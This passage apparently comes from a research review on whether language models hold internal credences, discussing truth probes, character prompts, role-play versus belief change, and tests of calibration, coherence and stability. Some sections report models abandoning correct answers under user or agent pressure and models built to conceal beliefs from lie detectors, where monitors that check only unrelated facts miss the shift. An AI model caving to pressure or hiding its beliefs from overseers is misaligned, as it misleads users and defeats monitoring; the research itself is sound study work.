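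In one example of weak commitment from the researchers' summary, the model, speaking as Darwin, asserted that the ether carries light. When the user objected that many experts disagreed, it replied, still in character, that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The prompt described Darwin as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, which might have encouraged the model to back down. But modesty can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on in-character answers defended true statements from the period 65% of the time.

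The probe scores agree only loosely with these tests. Statements one standard deviation above a character's mean score had a 27% chance of being defended, compared with 7% for those one standard deviation below. Probe results also depend on the layer. A probe trained on plain text fell to chance on Llama's chat format at layers 24 to 30 but worked at layer 56. The character-training figure of +0.12 appears to come from layer 30. At layer 56, with probes refitted to the trained model, character training raised the scores of period beliefs by 0.20 more than those of matched falsehoods. Training on in-character answers did not raise them more than the falsehoods.

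Training had rotated the truth direction, so refitting the probes was hard to avoid. The cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after character training. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed an equal or larger rise, so the main result does not depend on which probe is used. One character-training result does depend on it, because modern facts that the character's era had rejected lost some of their truth score with refitted probes but not with the original probe. The trained model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the base model, so at least its behavior shifted the same way as the refitted scores.

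### Topic, length, fiction and training

The truth representation seems to change most clearly for questions related to the conversation's topic, but the effect isn't strictly limited to them. In Gemma, the chakra conversation hardly affected the representation for general science questions, reversed it for questions about chakras, and also degraded it for questions about the model's own identity. The last effect makes sense because the model had called itself a god in that conversation. A monitor that checked only unrelated facts would have detected almost no change.

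A longer context does not necessarily change the representation more. Opposite day changed it in three exchanges. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the factuality margin swung back and forth after a few turns, depending on whose message came last. By contrast, a long science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun barely moved it. Sturgeon and colleagues tried to evoke a character with up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the character. This much longer context shifted the probe's output about half as far as a direct character prompt, although it also induced the character only half the time.

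The story result suggests that it matters who makes a claim and whether they mean it sincerely. In both stories, the user asked for fiction and the model supplied it. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name moved the margin more than the one about the sun, but much less than the conversations did. Fictional framing may protect the truth representation because the prompt makes the pretense explicit. However, the stories also differ from the conversations in format and content, and there were only two of them.

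When the researchers repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, the readings reversed in a similar way. Model size may matter more than who writes the model's replies. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly any, perhaps because the smallest model follows a long context less well. The evidence from outside the Gemma family is limited. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, so the longer tests had no reliable baseline.

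Training does not always change a model's internal truth representation more deeply than prompting does. A short character prompt and fine-tuning on in-character answers both left most truth scores in place, while a long conversation reversed some scores without changing any weights. Part of the difference may arise because Sturgeon and colleagues scored statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the model's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues report similar results with statements in the model's turn, so placement alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The conversations also included a record of the model apparently asserting and defending the false claims, which the character prompts lacked.

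### Playing a role or changing a belief?

Lampinen and colleagues favor the role-play reading. A language model learns from text by many authors and can continue any of them, so its factuality direction may represent what counts as true for whoever is speaking. On this view, the chakra conversation gives Gemma a role to play without changing its knowledge of the world. This fits well with the argument between two copies, where the margin changes sign with the speaker even though no new evidence arrives between messages. It also fits with the findings that a replayed transcript works as well as a real conversation and that the Darwin model stopped endorsing the ether when a user challenged it.

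If the model is role-playing, the ordinary facts should still be available somewhere inside it. Von Klinski and colleagues found a direction that still tracks those facts under short character prompts. Nobody has yet found one in the conversations where Gemma's probe readings reversed, and those readings reversed at every layer where the probe works.

On the belief-change reading, a model believes a claim for the length of a context if its state treats the claim as true, uses it to judge other claims and answers accordingly, even if the same weights would behave differently after another prompt. Schouten and colleagues' intervention supports this reading, because moving a premise along the truth direction changed how the model assessed the claims that followed from it. The selectivity of the changes also supports it, since a person who comes to believe in chakras does not usually lose confidence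 that sound cannot travel through a vacuum. Sturgeon and colleagues infer that a model that contradicts itself between two contexts may have adopted different beliefs, in which case it isn't lying in either.

The rapid swings in the staged argument are hard to reconcile with this reading, since beliefs do not normally reverse whenever the other side speaks. The reading also lacks causal evidence from Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality after the answer, so they could not test whether the factuality direction influences the answer. They did steer a related direction just before the answer. On the chakra questions, the added vector made "Yes" more likely without a conversation but "No" more likely after the chakra conversation. On the consciousness questions, it had the same effect in both contexts. The effect of a direction can therefore depend on the conversation, but this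 does not show that the reversed factuality scores influence Gemma's answers.

If Gemma was only playing a role, its factuality scores should recover as soon as the role ends, whereas if its belief had changed, they should stay reversed until it has a reason to revise that belief. One experiment came close to testing this. At the end of the chakra conversation, the user told the model that it was under evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model's scripted answer criticized them as misleading. The margin moved a long way back towards the facts but did not become clearly positive, and the margin for generic questions also fell. The added exchange both ended the role and gave reasons to reject the claims, so the partial recovery fits either interpretation. A cleaner test would end the role without criticizing anything the model had said.

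## Is what survives inside the model an unbiased credence?

When a probe still separates true claims from false ones while the model answers wrongly, it is tempting to conclude that the model privately holds an unbiased opinion. That conclusion runs together three claims:

- An outside classifier can decode the right answer from the model's activations.
- The model itself uses the information that the classifier decodes.
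- The model holds a graded degree of belief, which the misleading prompt leaves unchanged.

Most of the evidence supports only the claim that truth can be decoded from the model's activations. The probes on the quirky models and the new probe from von Klinski and colleagues ranked true claims above false ones, but a correct ranking doesn't show that the model relies on the direction the probe uses. Evidence on whether it does comes from interventions and is mixed. When Pandey removed the direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones, Gemma-2-27B agreed with every user who held a wrong opinion. Jayabahu's direction decoded the secret bit perfectly, but adding it to the activations almost never produced a truthful answer.

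Even if the model uses a direction, that direction may not encode a credence. The model could classify claims only as true or false and act on that classification, without representing being 70% sure. For a credence to survive a misleading prompt, its value must also stay the same, but AUROC, the usual metric in these experiments, measures only how well the scores rank true claims above false ones.

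### What a surviving credence would need

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. It should be coherent, which for degrees of belief means obeying the laws of probability and staying the same when a sentence is reworded. One decoding method should work across subjects. Finally, the representation should help determine what the model writes.

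These conditions describe beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation, which is what matters for a misleading prompt. A credence that survives such a prompt would need five properties:

1. Calibration: about 70% of the claims it puts at 0.7 are true.
2. Coherence: its values for a claim and for the claim's negation add up to 1.
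3. Stability: irrelevant changes to the prompt leave it alone.
4. Responsiveness: real evidence moves it in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.
5. A causal role: changing it changes the model's answers.

People can hold badly calibrated credences, so a number can be a credence without being well calibrated. Coherence and a causal role bear on whether it is a credence at all, and calibration bears on whether that credence is unbiased. Herrmann and Levinstein raise calibration only in a footnote, where they suggest testing it on claims a model could not know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

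### Where a probe gets its numbers

A logistic probe outputs a number between 0 and 1, but that number depends on how the probe was trained, even when the model's activations stay the same. Because the training labels are all 0 or 1, larger weights always fit them better if some direction separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly. The penalty that the experimenter puts on large weights then determines whether a typical true claim gets 0.9 or 0.999. Raising the share of true statements in the training set from 50% to 80% also adds about ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to every claim's log-odds, which moves a claim at 0.5 to 0.8.

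Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out a further problem with contrast-consistent search in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. A probe that gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation is perfectly consistent but has a confidence loss of 0.4² = 0.16. Moving to 0.99 and 0.01 cuts that loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs to the extremes however unsure the model may be, so at best the outputs show which claims the model accepts.

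An experimenter can recalibrate a probe on claims with known answers until, for example, 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are true. The probe then forecasts well, but Levinstein and Herrmann warn against attributing its forecasts to the model. They imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. The investor forecasts well by reversing the uncle's advice. Although these forecasts depend entirely on that advice, they aren't the uncle's opinions, because he bases his own trades on the opposite view.

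An error in the probe's constant term b distorts its probabilities even when the direction is right. Adding 2 to every truth score moves a claim at +1 (probability 0.73) to +3 (0.95) and one at −1 (0.27) to +1 (0.73), but leaves the ranking unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a shift when they fitted a probe on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. The probe still ranked the statements well, with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B, against a ceiling of about 0.98. They conclude that only the offset changed, though the direction may also have changed slightly in Llama, given its lower AUROC. Because of the offset shift, they compare groups of statements instead of interpreting individual scores.

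A chat format provides no evidence about the world, so if the raw scores were credences, they would fail the stability test. Recalibrating the probe for each format would remove the shift in scores, but the zero point would then be set from outside the model. Recalibration could also hide a real effect, because if a prompt made a model more credulous about everything, all its truth scores would rise together and recalibration would remove that rise.

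Character prompts can give implausible results if probe scores are read literally as log-odds. In Llama 3.3 70B, these prompts lowered the average score of simple, timeless truths by 2.38, of absurd falsehoods by 1.99, and of the characters' own period beliefs by only 0.91. A fall of 2.38 in log-odds would lower a credence of 0.95 to 0.64. Asking a model to answer as Charles Darwin is unlikely to make it doubt elementary facts that much. These figures also come from layer 30, where the plain-text probe ranked chat-format statements no better than chance.

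### Negation and common belief

Levinstein and Herrmann tested an existing kind of supervised probe on LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, the probe was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 37% to 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 53% to 60%.

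Probes trained with contrast-consistent search on pairs of sentences and their negations did no better. They reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because they had mostly learned to detect the word "not".

Later results resolve much of this objection. When trained on negated statements, Laubrock's probes perfectly separated true ones from false ones in six models. Levinstein and Herrmann had expected broader training data to help. Their main worry is that people can label only claims whose truth they know, and on such claims truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to check online. Coherence requirements cannot separate truth from these properties either, because properties other than truth can satisfy them equally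 well, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for contrast-consistent search.

Schouten and colleagues accept that their probes may track commonly held beliefs, and consider the results useful regardless of whose beliefs they are. Sturgeon and colleagues partly address this possibility with an experiment. They fitted a second probe to separate falsehoods a character would endorse from falsehoods the character would reject. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003), so the truth probe was not simply tracking what the character would say. It could still track today's consensus, which agrees with the truth labels. Common misconceptions would make a better test, because many people believe them but others can confidently label them false.

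A still harder test uses models that conceal a belief. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and used their written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs. Every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification had favored beliefs that appear in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

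### Tests of coherence

Betting on incoherent probabilities can guarantee a loss. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its opposite, and treats these as fair prices for tickets that pay 1. Buying both tickets costs 1.20 and exactly one of them pays, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a version of this test for language models that also asks for the probability of one event under several descriptions, to see whether the answer changes with the wording.

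Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts of stock returns. The forecasts were substantially incoherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make them ten times more incoherent. But these were stated forecasts, so there could still be a coherent credence inside the model, with the readout adding the error.

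Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, applied a probe to the internals of twelve models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The probe divides probability among "true", "false" and "neither", the last for claims about invented things. They took readings for a claim P, another claim x, and the sentence "Given x, P", and checked whether one underlying distribution could produce all three. At most 0.21% of these sets fit exactly in any model and subject, but most came close. The typical correction needed to make a set fit was 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for word definitions.

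This coherence test counts "Given x, P" as true only where P itself is true, so in a coherent set of probabilities, that sentence can never be more probable than P alone. But under Bayes' rule, good evidence for P should make P more probable. A model could therefore pass the test without responding properly to supporting evidence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad describe the readings as estimates of support, not as observations of a single hidden credence.

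### Tests of stability

The same experiment also measured how well a belief holds up beside other claims. If a model accepts that Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out that it is in Sweden, the Norwegian claim is fragile, however strong it looks alone. For an accepted claim P, the measure is

stability of P = share of other claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t

Here x ranges over the claims the model does not reject, and the threshold t is the lowest "true" reading among the claims it accepts. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions.

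Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user dispute each belief three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its original answer moved more for the less stable belief. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 per challenge, and the confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in only 11 combinations. High stability is also not always desirable, since a false belief that resists all evidence would score highly.

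In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured how many true statements stop being counted as true when claims about nonexistent things start being counted as true. Claims about newly invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates, caused more of these losses than claims from well-known fiction. Up to 32.7% of the true statements that had counted as true lost that status in the probe tests, and up to 36.3% did in the models' answers.

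The two figures measure different things. For the answers, the experimenters put 100 such claims in the prompt, which changed the model's input. For the probes, they trained a new classifier with the claims relabeled as true, but the model's activations for the test statements stayed the same. The 32.7% therefore reflects how close invented claims lie to true ones in activation space and does not measure whether a prompt changes a belief.

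Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that repeating a question is a poor test of whether a model's answer is stable. They selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. With misleading context added, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer after reading that six other AI agents had said Jacob Palis.

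Xu and colleagues predicted which answers would hold from the model's answers to related questions:

neighbor consistency = p(target) · [p₁ · p₂ · … · p_m]^(1/m)

Each p is the share of samples in which the model answers correctly. If p is 1 for the target question and 0.9 and 0.4 for two related questions, the score is 1 × √0.36 = 0.6. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 points on the 35% with the lowest. This fits the idea that related beliefs support a belief. But the score counts only correct answers, so a perfectly coherent set of false beliefs would score close to zero, and the score may just measure how much a model knows about a topic.

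### One number behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for credences from the outside, by asking whether one number per case could predict many different answers. Their cases came from screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. For decision j, Smolin and Wilder assumed

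log-odds of acting = α_j + β_j · ln[z/(1 − z)]

where z is the degree of belief, which is the same for all 16 prompts. In the most capable models, a z inferred from some answers put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Allowing two numbers per case did not help. For the best models, one plainly stated probability was enough for over 90% of this predictive performance.

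Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model's behavior alone, partly because a model cannot collect on a bet. Smolin and Wilder's result weakens that doubt and is good evidence that capable models act on something graded. They also tested three framings that call for the same decisions: acting above a probability of 33%, acting when a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and taking a bet at two to one. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions and were often more reluctant to bet. In the strongest model, the differences almost disappeared.

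However, like other measures based on outputs, their formula cannot distinguish a changed threshold from a changed belief. If a framing added δ to the log-odds of belief in every case, the constant α_j would absorb the resulting β_jδ, and the fit would be the same.

The table shows how tests of internal readings bear on the five requirements. No published experiment appears to have tested one probe against all five under a misleading prompt.

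| Requirement | Who tested it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Levinstein and Herrmann, on scientific facts | Concerns the probe's own forecasts; no misleading prompts |
| Coherence across negation | Levinstein and Herrmann; Laubrock | Early probes failed; probes trained on negations ranked them correctly |
| Stability | Schouten and colleagues; Sturgeon and colleagues | Irrelevant premises and chat format both moved the scores |
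| Response to evidence | Schouten and colleagues | Right direction on average; no check of the size against Bayes' rule |
| Causal role | Schouten and colleagues; Pandey; Jayabahu | Clear effects in some models, almost none in others |

### When is a shift a bias at all?

An unbiased credence should still respond to prompts, because prompts also carry evidence. How much a user's statement should change it depends on how reliable the user is. Take the claim from the opening example, which starts at a log-odds of +2 (0.88), and suppose that users are right about such claims 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a user's denial should then lower the log-odds by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, to +0.61 (0.65). If the log-odds instead fall to −1, the denial justifies 1.39 of the 3-point drop, and only the other 1.61 points are bias.

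Six independent users of the same reliability should lower the log-odds by 8.3, enough to overturn almost any belief. If five of them copied the sixth, the shift should still be 1.39, the same as for one user. Whether the Qwen model was wrong to give up the answer "Marcelo Viana" therefore depends on what it had reason to assume about the six other agents, which the accuracy figures don't show. A better test would vary the reliability and independence of the sources and check whether the shift changes accordingly. The evidence on claimed expertise is mixed so far, with a small effect in Wang and colleagues' experiments and a large one in those of Joswin and colleagues.

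Demonstrations raise a different problem, because they define a task, and a swapped label may be the right answer under the prompt's convention.

The clearest biases come from features that carry no information, such as the order of the examples or a random number before an unrelated question, because these justify no shift in credence. Irrelevant passages also carry no information, so a Bayesian would ignore them. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), which applies the standards of Bayesian epistemology, reports high confidence and accuracy when the prompt contains the right evidence, but low confidence when the evidence is irrelevant. However, instead of its credence, the model may have reported how well the passage supported its answer.

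Measuring a shift requires a baseline, but even a "neutral" prompt may influence the model's answers. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. To check this, they sampled five answers per question under a system prompt that set up the assistant role, and dropped every question the assistant got wrong. This baseline is sensible for detecting lies, but it covers only one of the many roles a model can take and excludes any false beliefs the assistant may have.

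Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no prompt can avoid this problem, since a model may respond to anything the prompt contains or leaves out. They note that economists have raised the same problem about people. Someone who answers differently when a question is reframed may have reasonably taken the framing as a hint.

### One credence, many, or none in particular

If a model had a single context-free credence for each claim, a monitor could read it under any prompt. But that credence also wouldn't reflect legitimate evidence in the prompt, so it could only be a starting point for a judgment. Such a credence may not exist for some topics. In the conversations Lampinen and colleagues studied, the factuality readings reversed at every layer where their probe worked.

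The alternative is that the model has a separate conditional credence for each context. Schouten and colleagues take this view when they distinguish a model's probability for a hypothesis alone, P(H), from its probability given a premise, P(H | Q). Smolin and Wilder found support for it by having two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asking for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Two copies of one model can therefore reach different degrees of belief from the same evidence.

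On this view, bias is a faulty relation between a model's credences under different prompts. Adding irrelevant text should leave a credence unchanged, and adding evidence should update it by Bayes' rule. Without such constraints, no answer would count as biased, because any answer would express some credence conditional on its prompt.

A credence might also be a range. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) attaches several small trained add-ons to one fixed model and takes the lowest and highest probability they give to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds every rival's highest. An answer with a range of 0.55 to 0.70 beats one with 0.20 to 0.40, but not one with 0.20 to 0.60. These ranges reflect differences between the add-ons, but someone studying prompts could build similar ranges from equally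 reasonable wordings of a question.

An indeterminate credence is weaker than a range, since the model's state might make one claim more probable than another without fixing a number for either. This would fit the shift between plain text and chat format, where the probe's scores moved together and the order of the claims stayed mostly the same. However, the model may instead correct for the format when it uses the information that the probe reads. To help distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could offer the model the same bets in both formats and find the probe score at which it starts to accept them. If that threshold moves by as much as the scores did, the model is correcting for the format, and it may have a definite credence despite the shifting scores. If the threshold stays the same, the format changes the model's decisions as well as the probe's scores.
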